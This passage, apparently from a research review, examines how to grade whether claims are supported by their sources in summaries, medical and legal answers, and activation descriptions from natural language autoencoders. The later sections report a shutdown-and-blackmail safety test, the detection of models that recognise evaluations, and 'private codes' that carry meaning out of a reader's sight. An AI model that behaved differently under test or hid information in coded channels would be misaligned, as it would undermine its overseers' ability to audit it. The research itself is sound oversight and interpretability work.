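| List them separately for each type of error | 73.8% | 68.0% |

The instructions for the last method defined circumstantial inference, and ChatGPT found more of these inferences with it. But human annotators labeled all such inferences as errors, so part of the improvement came from rejecting claims that some readers would accept.

More recent papers still differ on this. The grading instructions in *Don't Scroll Back* (2026) don't count "reasonable inference" as an error, so a grader who follows them would probably pass "their son". *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) instead gives some sentences in meeting summaries a separate label, "ambiguous". A sentence can get this label because the writer has added a common-sense premise that makes it noticeably harder to check, or because the writer has interpreted events using a social or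 cultural value that the source doesn't state.

The largest recent comparison uses a yes-or-no check. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, had 28 models summarise 1,800 conversations and measured the share of facts in each summary that the conversation supports. Most models did worst on everyday chat. For GPT-5, 6.9% of the facts in chat summaries were unsupported, compared with 1.8% for meetings, even though the meetings were nearly 50 times as long.

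Zhou and colleagues conclude that models are especially prone to hallucinate about informal conversations. They may be right, but their everyday chats come from the same two collections that Ferracane and colleagues used, so some of the unsupported facts are probably circumstantial inferences. The same doubt applies to their finding that reasoning can make models less faithful. For one large Qwen3 model, the share of unsupported facts was 6.1% in the reasoning version and 4.7% in the ordinary version. A model that reasons more may invent more, or it may draw more sound inferences that the grader rejects. Regrading the unsupported facts with three grades would help distinguish these explanations.

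### Reports on customer calls

Cresta, a contact-centre software company, sells a tool that answers questions such as "Why did the customer choose the plan?" Customers rarely state their reasons in full, so the tool is designed to give interpretations. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cresta's researchers built a benchmark for checking these answers.

When two annotators judged the claims without guidance, their kappa was only 0.28. The researchers then wrote a procedure that they call "Decompose, Decouple, Detach". Annotators break a claim into small parts, separate concrete words from interpretive ones, and check the relation between the parts on its own. For the claim "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage", they work through four steps:

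1. Find explicit mentions of the concrete things, such as the plan and the dentist.
2. Check descriptive words, such as "specific". The evidence may be explicit or implied.
3. Check words that interpret the customer's feelings or behaviour, such as "chose". Implied evidence is enough.
4. Check the relation, here that the customer chose the plan because of the dentist.

A claim passes only if every part of it does. This one passes because the customer mentions wanting a particular dentist and then asks to change the plan.

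The procedure raised kappa to 0.58. Kappa reached 0.82 only after the annotators discussed their disagreements and the researchers removed the claims that were still ambiguous. They removed 31 claims about feelings and 53 about relations, and kept 410. Removing disputed claims raises agreement whether or not the guidelines are good, so the increase to 0.58 is better evidence that the procedure works than the later increase to 0.82.

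The disputed claims would also be the hardest to give a middle grade. One customer says, "I'm concerned because I haven't received my VividCare Essentials Card yet," and the claim is that the customer was frustrated. Another says they are happy with a new plan's coverage, and the claim is that they chose the plan for its coverage. Some annotators thought the customer's recent move was a more likely reason. A company that wants to know why its customers buy things can't leave such claims out.

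Shin and colleagues then tested 17 models on the 410 claims with four sets of instructions. The table gives the models' F1 scores for finding unsupported claims. In both columns, the models could write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Grader | Brief instructions | Step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
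| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The steps helped the OpenAI models in the table and hurt the two Claude models. The researchers adjusted the instruction format only for o1, which may explain part of the difference. All the scores would probably be lower on real reports, which include the ambiguous claims.

The instructions also require particular inferences. If a customer asks how to file a complaint after discussing a slow delivery, the grader must conclude that the delivery annoyed the customer. The rule makes sense for counting complaints across thousands of calls, but it treats a likely reading as certain. A yes-or-no check then gives the same verdict for that customer as for one who said, "I'm annoyed."

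The middle grade would help only a little, because most of the sound claims would receive it. Recording how likely each interpretation is, or how many annotators accepted it, would be more informative.

### Medical answers backed by quotations

Some medical systems try to avoid the problem by quoting their evidence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 invented clinical questions. The models had to answer from American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and attach an exact quotation to every claim. A model grader judged whether the quotations alone supported the claim fully, partially or not at all, or contradicted it.

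Most models could quote accurately, but their quotations often left out part of the evidence. Claude Opus 5 attached at least one accurate quotation to 98.0% of its claims, yet the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. If partial support counts as a pass, both models score about 98%.

The grader also recorded how each claim fell short. A claim *adds* a point if the point isn't in the quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation didn't mention 12 weeks. A claim *overstates* a point that is in the quotation if it turns "may" into "should", extends advice for one group of patients to everyone, or presents an association as a cause.

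This distinction changes how the models compare. The table shows the results from three graders for claims with at least one accurate quotation.

| Grader | Fully supported: Claude Opus 5 | Fully supported: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Overstated: Claude Opus 5 | Overstated: Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.8% | 66.9% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.9% | 61.2% | 5.7% | 12.9% |
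| Grok 4.3 | 29.6% | 50.0% | 4.2% | 10.5% |

All three graders found that Claude Opus 5 overstated its quotations no more often than Gemini 3.6 Flash did, and two found that it did so less than half as often. A yes-or-no check makes Opus look far less reliable than Gemini, but most of Opus's failures were additions.

Many of those additions were already in the guidelines. When DeepSeek V4 Flash searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, it found the missing evidence for 316 of 345 claims. Counting those claims as supported raises Claude Opus 5's rate from 37.1% to 85.1%. A program confirmed that the new quotations were genuine, but not that they supported the claims, so the higher figure depends on the grader's judgment. Telling the models to quote evidence for every point also raised Claude Opus 5's rate, to 54.0%.

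An added point can therefore deserve any of the three grades. It is directly derivable if the guideline states it somewhere else, and ungrounded if the model made it up. It can also be inferable, as when GLM-5.2 wrote that certain statins can lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50% but quoted only that they achieve "high-intensity" reductions. A cardiologist would know that the two descriptions mean the same thing, but the grader could not use outside knowledge, so it counted the figure as an addition.

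To validate the main grader, DeepSeek V4 Flash, two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts. Kappa was 0.853 between the two researchers, and 0.858 and 0.810 between the grader and each of them. Both researchers agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" verdicts. Of the 30 claims it graded "partially supported", one researcher considered four fully supported and the other considered five, so the grader seems slightly strict.

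This test covered judgments of how much support a claim had, not of whether it added a point or overstated one. Judgments of the second kind look less reliable, since the three graders counted 54, 37 and 27 overstated claims for Claude Opus 5.

### Why a patient's record needs a stricter rule

Ferracane and colleagues point out that inferring diabetes from a conversation about blood sugar matters more than inferring that two people are related. The conversation alone doesn't make diabetes very likely, because doctors also discuss blood sugar with patients who are pregnant, take steroids or have a family history of diabetes.

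Even a sound inference can mislead people who later read a record. A reader of a news summary can usually find the article, but a doctor who opens a patient's notes a year later may have no recording of the consultation, and will probably take an inferred "has diabetes" as a colleague's diagnosis. If a model then summarises the notes, a grounding check will rate the diagnosis as directly derivable, the highest grade, even though no one has confirmed it.

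An error in a patient's record can also do far more harm than one in a news summary, so it can be worth checking every inference in the record even if few of them are wrong.

The claim should get the same grade in both settings because the evidence for it is the same, but the rule for acting on the grade should change. Abridge makes software that writes notes from medical consultations, and it employed two of the three researchers behind circumstantial inference. According to HLTH (2025), a health-industry events company, Abridge classifies unsupported claims separately by support and by severity. An invented remark about a patient's holiday and an invented allergy can therefore get the same grade but be handled differently.

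### Legal claims

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial legal research tools and GPT-4 on 202 questions. For each correct answer, they also judged how it used its sources. Their labels look like three grades of support, but they measure something else:

| Label | Meaning | Case cited for the right to same-sex marriage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The source supports the claim | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
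| Misgrounded | The source doesn't support the claim | *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Hallucination |
| Ungrounded | The answer cites no source | None | Incomplete |

"Ungrounded" here means that a citation is missing, and the middle label is the worst of the three. There is no separate label for inferences. An incorrect answer counts as a hallucination regardless of its citations. By this standard, the three commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions.

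Those tools are now old, but false citations are still a problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

Citations to the wrong case are fairly easy to catch. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered real citations and asked 14 model configurations to find the mistakes. The models caught 93% to 100% of citations to the wrong case, but when only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs. They tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) likewise found that misrepresented content was the hardest type of error to detect.

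A claim can also match its source and still misstate the law. One tool answered a question about abortion law using a real case that described the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. An ordinary grounding check could pass the answer because it compares the claim only with the case.

### Does an authority license the claim?

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, argue that legal answers need a different test, which is whether an authority licenses the claim. To do that, the authority has to exist, support the claim, apply to the case, be current, and have the legal force that the answer gives it.

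In the main example, someone has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure gives 30 days in an ordinary civil case, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The answer "Yes, 30 days" cites a real and relevant rule but is wrong for this person.

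The correct answer is an inference. Neither rule mentions this person or the Department of Veterans Affairs, so the reader has to add that the department is a federal agency. A strict yes-or-no check would reject the 60-day answer because the source doesn't state it. A lenient check given only the 30-day rule might accept the wrong answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) carries a similar risk because its instructions forbid the grader to use outside legal knowledge. This stops the grader from relying on memory, but it also prevents it from detecting an exception missing from the text.

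Taranukhin and Shwartz include a label for such inferences. Support is "inferential" if the claim follows from the source through an explicit legal step, such as applying a definition or an exception. Their other labels are direct support, partial support, contradiction, no address (the source doesn't address the point), out of scope (the source doesn't apply) and unsettled (authorities conflict or none decides the point). They expect that annotators may agree less about inferential support than about whether a source exists.

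So far the researchers have only a small demonstration. They wrote three answers to each of six questions, including one that simply applied the usual rule or accepted the question's premise. None of those six answers relied on an invented source, and all stayed on topic, but five failed the new test. Because the researchers wrote the answers to show particular mistakes, this shows only that the test can separate answers with those mistakes from sound ones. They say their case would be weaker if the test rarely changed the results for real systems.

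A legal conclusion fits the middle grade when it comes from applying a clear rule to known facts, as in the 60-day answer. It fits less well when it depends on what is missing from the source. An exception or a later judgment can defeat an inference that looked certain, so the grader needs all the rules that might apply, not just the one cited.

Some legal arguments don't fit the grading scale. A lawyer may properly ask a court to extend an old ruling to a new situation, even if the court will probably refuse. The middle grade requires a claim to be certain or very likely, and "The court will extend the ruling" is neither. Taranukhin and Shwartz would accept the argument if the lawyer describes current law accurately, presents the extension as an argument and discloses the rulings against it. Those conditions concern honesty about the law, which a scale of support doesn't measure.

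The grades also don't measure a source's legal force. If a dissenting judge writes that a search was illegal, the claim "The dissent says the search was illegal" is directly derivable. But "The search was illegal" is not the court's ruling, even though the dissent contains those words. Adding more grades wouldn't fix this, so it makes more sense to keep the grades and check authority separately, much as *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) checks whether a source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it applies to the claim.

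### When two grades are enough

A yes-or-no check is enough for a medical answer that is supposed to include a quotation for every point. Readers should be able to check the answer without reasoning beyond the quotations, so an inferred claim fails for the same practical reason as an invented one. People improving the system still need to know why each claim failed, because a missing quotation and an exaggerated recommendation need different fixes.

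A lenient yes-or-no check is also enough for much contact-centre analysis, provided the buyer knows the claims are interpretations. It is harder to decide how strong the evidence has to be, and adding a separate grade for claims the customer stated outright doesn't solve that problem.

Three grades are more useful for summaries of ordinary conversations and patients' notes. These summaries contain both statements and inferences, and different people may rely on the same text. A friend who missed the conversation can accept the inference that Johnny is Greg and Betsy's son, but a school deciding who may collect him should confirm it.

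## What changes when the claims describe a model's internal states?

Some claims are about what happens inside a language model while it reads a text. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for putting activations into words. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. Another copy, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The two copies train together, and the verbalizer gets more reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The pair is called a natural language autoencoder. Anthropic has used such pairs to look for problems in its Claude models before release.

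The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations ÷ error of always guessing the average activation)

The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8. Because the reward depends only on the rebuilt numbers, a description can score high and still be false, so researchers also check it against the text the model was reading, much as they would check a summary.

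That check doesn't work well when the description reports something the text never states. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer called Kyle was going to shut it down and was having an affair. The model didn't blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the description of one activation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

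A strict yes-or-no check would reject this claim as invented, while a lenient one might pass it because the scenario does look contrived. But the lenient check would pass the claim just as easily if the verbalizer had made a lucky guess.

### The same claim under all three grades

Suppose a description says, "The model suspects that someone is testing it." A prompt doesn't state what its reader will suspect, so a grader has to drop the opening words and grade "Someone is testing the model". The grade then depends on the prompt. Here are three invented ones:

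| What the model was reading | Grade |
|---|---|
| "This is a test of your arithmetic. A library opened in March 1998 and flooded in June 2024. How old was it when it flooded?" | Directly derivable |
| "Question 14 of 40. A library opened in March 1998 and flooded in June 2024. How old was it when it flooded? Reply with one letter. Wrong answers lose a mark." | Inferable |
| "My daughter wants to know how old our library was when it flooded. It opened in March 1998 and the flood was in June 2024." | Ungrounded |

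None of these grades shows whether the model represented the claim in the activation. The first prompt contains the word "test", but an activation comes from a single layer at a single token and may not have kept that information. The verbalizer could still have guessed it, since short arithmetic questions often come from tests.

With the second prompt, the activation may encode only that the text is a numbered question. The verbalizer is also a capable language model and could have inferred the rest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the most worrying possibility, because the description would then include an inference that the original model didn't make.

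With the third prompt, the model may have suspected a test anyway, perhaps because its training included many similar questions. If *D* is the prompt and *θ* is what the model learned in training, the activation is *h* = f(*D*, *θ*). A grounding check uses only *D*, but *h* can also contain information from training and can lose some of the information in the prompt.

The value of each grade also changes. A directly derivable claim about the prompt adds nothing an auditor couldn't learn by reading the prompt. An ungrounded claim is usually a mistake, but if it is right about the model, it may be the most useful part of the description.

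Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of activations from well before the answer suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt later mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then found training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers. The claim that the user's first language was Russian was ungrounded and may well have been false, but it was a good clue to what the model was doing.

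### What the graders check

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and compare each with the text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or details. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might correctly identify the subject as Joseon dynasty records but wrongly say that the text refers to a particular set, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Most false claims were related to the text. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

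The researchers therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur. This is sensible, but a theme is easier to guess than a name, and a verbalizer could repeat the same wrong guess.

The "inferable" grade is of little use for claims like the one about the *Sillok*, because a text either refers to a book or doesn't. Thinking that the text probably should have mentioned the book is no reason to pass the claim. Inference matters more for claims about the writer or the situation, such as "The writer is not a native English speaker".

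Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give a fuller measurement. Their model grader, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, labels each claim supported, contradicted, unsupported or not assessed. It has to quote the text for the first two labels. "Reasonable entailments" count as supported, so the scheme merges the directly derivable and inferable grades. These are the results for four autoencoders that Anthropic released for other companies' models:

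| Model described | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description those claims take up | Correct answers about the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

For the last column, the grader was given only the description and answered multiple-choice questions about the text, such as its topic, sentiment or tense. It did well even though most claims in the descriptions failed the check.

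One example helps explain how both results can hold. In the text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly says that the text is giving someone's real name, but it offers Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell as the name. A reader would learn the subject of the sentence from this description but be misled about the name.

A separate inferable grade would not make these descriptions look much better. Reasonable inferences already count as supported, so the third grade could only divide the supported claims, which are 7% to 24% of those assessed. The failure rates could still be too high if the grader rejected sound inferences. A model made all the judgments, and Lek and colleagues list their reliance on automated judgments as a limitation.

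Lek and colleagues also leave out claims about hidden computation and predictions of what comes next. A claim such as "The model suspects a test" would therefore probably be graded "not assessed". The figure of over 75% measures how well the descriptions match the text, not the share of statements about the model's thinking that are false.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) treats such claims in much the same way. Its grader instructions say that claims the grader can't check, including those about "the model's inner state", should "earn nothing and cost nothing". The table compares the three approaches.

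| Study | Verdict | Inferences from the text | Claims about the model's thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Each claim true or false, with notes on how specific and how relevant it is | No separate grade | Outside the claim check |
| Lek and colleagues | Each claim supported, contradicted, unsupported or not assessed | Supported, if reasonable | Not assessed |
| Bazzani and Mossing | Whole description scored from 1 to 9 | No separate grade | No effect on the score if the grader can't check them |

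None of these studies reports a separate grade for inferable claims, and none compares three-way grading with yes-or-no grading of the same descriptions. The evidence on that comparison still comes from work on ordinary text.

Bazzani and Mossing do use the words "explicit" and "implied" in another set of instructions, but to mark how directly a description makes a claim. The three grades instead measure how directly the source supports the claim. Under these other instructions, a grader reads only the descriptions and decides what they indicate about a writer, such as the writer's first language. A description that calls the writer Japanese would be explicit, and one that only hints at it would be implied.

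### Reducing false claims

More training doesn't reliably make descriptions more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. When Lek and colleagues repeated the method on three smaller models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

They suggest that the reward is part of the cause, because some kinds of information don't increase it. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that rules out up and down is informative, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions did. The reconstructor's best single guess therefore doesn't improve, and the verbalizer gets no reward for the information.

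Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added. The verbalizer gets a higher reward if its description helps remove the noise, so narrowing the possibilities raises the reward even when the average stays the same. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 81.3% to 72.8% for Apertus. Accuracy on the questions about the text changed by less than one percentage point. This is a clear improvement, but most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and the new reward doesn't require claims to match the text either.

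Bazzani and Mossing reward accuracy directly. After 500 rounds of ordinary training on Qwen3-8B, they added 50 rounds in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description for accuracy. It checked claims about the text against the text, and predictions against four sampled continuations. If *s* is the score from 1 to 9, the extra reward is

β × (*s* − 5) / 4, with β = 0.0213

A score above 5 adds to the reward, a score below 5 subtracts from it, and a score of 5 leaves it unchanged. The reported result is a substantial improvement in the accuracy of claims that a grader can check against the text.

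Their earlier attempt, which rewarded accuracy throughout training, made descriptions vaguer. One text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary verbalizer invented links to Berkeley and to Loyola in Chicago. The verbalizer trained for accuracy throughout called it an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is less likely to be wrong but also much less specific. The short period of accuracy training at the end made descriptions only slightly vaguer.

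A grounding check can't easily detect this problem, because vague claims tend to get good grades. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text saying that Carl Reiner hosted the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards on 9 March 2002. The claim "An award ceremony was held" would be directly derivable, but it omits nearly everything in the text.

Zhao and colleagues therefore measure how much of the text a description preserves. Using only the description, another model answers one question about the text's general meaning and one about a detail, and a grader compares its answers with the text. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, their best method using that model scored 0.593 out of 1 for general meaning and 0.624 for details. The strongest earlier method scored 0.454 and 0.531.

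These results don't contradict the finding that themes are more reliable than details, because they measure whether a description answers chosen questions, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how many of its claims were true. A description could answer both questions correctly and still contain ten made-up claims.

### Testing the model instead of the text

Claims about a model's internal state need evidence from the model. One approach is to plant something in the model that the text doesn't mention and check whether a description of the model's internal state includes it. Bazzani and Mossing used 20 versions of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. Claude Opus 4.8 read each description and guessed three words, and the description counted as a success if one was the secret word.

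Another test involved adding a pattern of numbers associated with a concept to the model's activations while the model read unrelated text, then checking whether the description mentioned the concept. A check against the text would mark a correct answer in either test as made up.

The extra training for accuracy made the verbalizer worse at reporting the added concepts, plausibly because it learned to keep to what the text was likely to contain. If so, training against a grounding check can remove some of the information that makes these descriptions useful. The other tests showed no meaningful decline, so the harm may be limited.

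Bazzani and Mossing also tested facts that the text reveals only indirectly. They collected blog posts for which they knew the writer's age group, old books for which they knew the historical period, and English essays for which they knew the writer's first language. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. Qwen3-8B usually identified these facts more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the documents themselves.

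Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both read the documents, so whether "The writer's first language is Japanese" is inferable may depend on the reader, as it did for the claim about golf's green jacket. The better results from the descriptions don't prove that Qwen's activations contained the conclusion. The activations may have contained only clues, such as unusual grammar, from which the verbalizer or the model reading the description inferred the writer's first language.

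Some claims are about what a model would have done in different circumstances. To test such claims, Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If Qwen chose the marked answer but answered correctly without the mark, the mark had influenced it. Checking a claim against the text could not establish this influence. Descriptions got better at revealing it during the first 100 rounds of training, but did not improve after that.

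Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no such answer against which to check suspicions of being tested, so they changed the conditions and looked at how often descriptions mentioned a test. They took 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and counted a transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. More than 5% of transcripts were counted as test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%, or two transcripts out of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

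They also rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary requests, much as the third library prompt rewrites the second. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, although some differences were small enough to be chance. It also rose and fell as expected when they moved the model's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested.

The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. This agreement shows that the grader could tell whether a description mentioned a test, but it doesn't show whether the model suspected it was being tested.

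Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that none of these experiments shows that the model believes it is being tested. Something in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but it could represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. Rewriting "Question 14 of 40" as a parent's question removes both the exam format and the reason to suspect a test, so it can't show whether the model was responding to the format or suspected a test.

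The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on the purpose. An auditor who worries that a model behaves differently in tests mainly needs to know whether the model can tell tests from real use and whether the difference affects its behaviour. Someone who wants to say what the model *believes* needs more evidence than that.

Editing a description and observing the effect on the model gives stronger evidence that the activation matters. As Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to end the couplet with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This supports the claim that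 the model had planned a rhyme, but it doesn't support every other claim in the same description.

### Another meaning of "grounded"

Research on these systems also uses the word "grounded" in a sense that has nothing to do with whether a text supports a claim. In Dingeto (2026), *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a claim is grounded if the reconstructor depends on it. Dingeto changes one claim in a description to a false alternative, such as "opened in 1998" to "opened in 1989", and measures how much worse the rebuilt activation becomes. If *r* is the reconstruction score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the claim is grounded when

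*r*(original description) − *r*(description with the claim changed) > *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold chosen by the researcher. Grounding and truth can then combine in four ways:

| | The claim is true of the text | The claim is false of the text |
|---|---|---|
| **The reconstructor depends on it** | Grounded and true | Grounded but false |
| **The reconstructor doesn't depend on it** | True but not grounded | Neither |

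Surprisingly, a claim can be grounded but false. For example, a verbalizer might write "silver" whenever a story contains a lantern, and the reconstructor might learn to read "silver" as "lantern". The word then helps rebuild the activation even though nothing in the story is silver. Dingeto calls such a habit a private code.

To look for these codes, Dingeto trained small autoencoders on stories and marketplace scenes generated from templates, so the true answers were known exactly. Private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. In the affected parts of the templates, the share of claims that were grounded was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the share of grounded claims in the coded parts fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims mostly stayed grounded,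 so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

Something similar happened with Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. The reconstructor depended on 48% of the words the verbalizer reported from the text, but only 6% of those words were really there.

Most specific claims in a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B failed the test in the opposite way. Its descriptions had a reconstruction score of 0.84, but the reconstructor depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The share was 4.2% with the most lenient threshold and 1.6% with the strictest. The test misses some claims that matter, so these figures are lower bounds. The score survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that the reconstructor relied mostly on the general subject.

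Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested claims by deleting them instead. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones on average, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. Deletion also measures the effect of the whole claim, not just the detail that makes it false. A false claim that "the library opened in 1989" still indicates that the text is about a library, so deleting it could harm reconstruction even if changing the year would make no difference.

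The two senses of "grounded" could easily cause confusion in a published comparison. Lek and colleagues found about 7% of assessed claims supported for a Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, while Dingeto found about 2% of specific claims grounded for what appears to be the same one. The first figure measures support from the text and the second measures the reconstructor's dependence on the wording, so they estimate different quantities. Under the three grades, a private code is ungrounded, and a true claim that the reconstructor ignores is still directly derivable or inferable.

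As a remedy, Dingeto proposes training the original model to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations, then checking claims with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations directly. On Pythia-160M, this training raised the share of reported words that were true from 6% to 44%. The probe ranked a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the training.

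A probe gives better evidence that an activation contains a fact than any check against the text. But it works only for facts chosen in advance, and a stored fact may not affect the model's behaviour. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.
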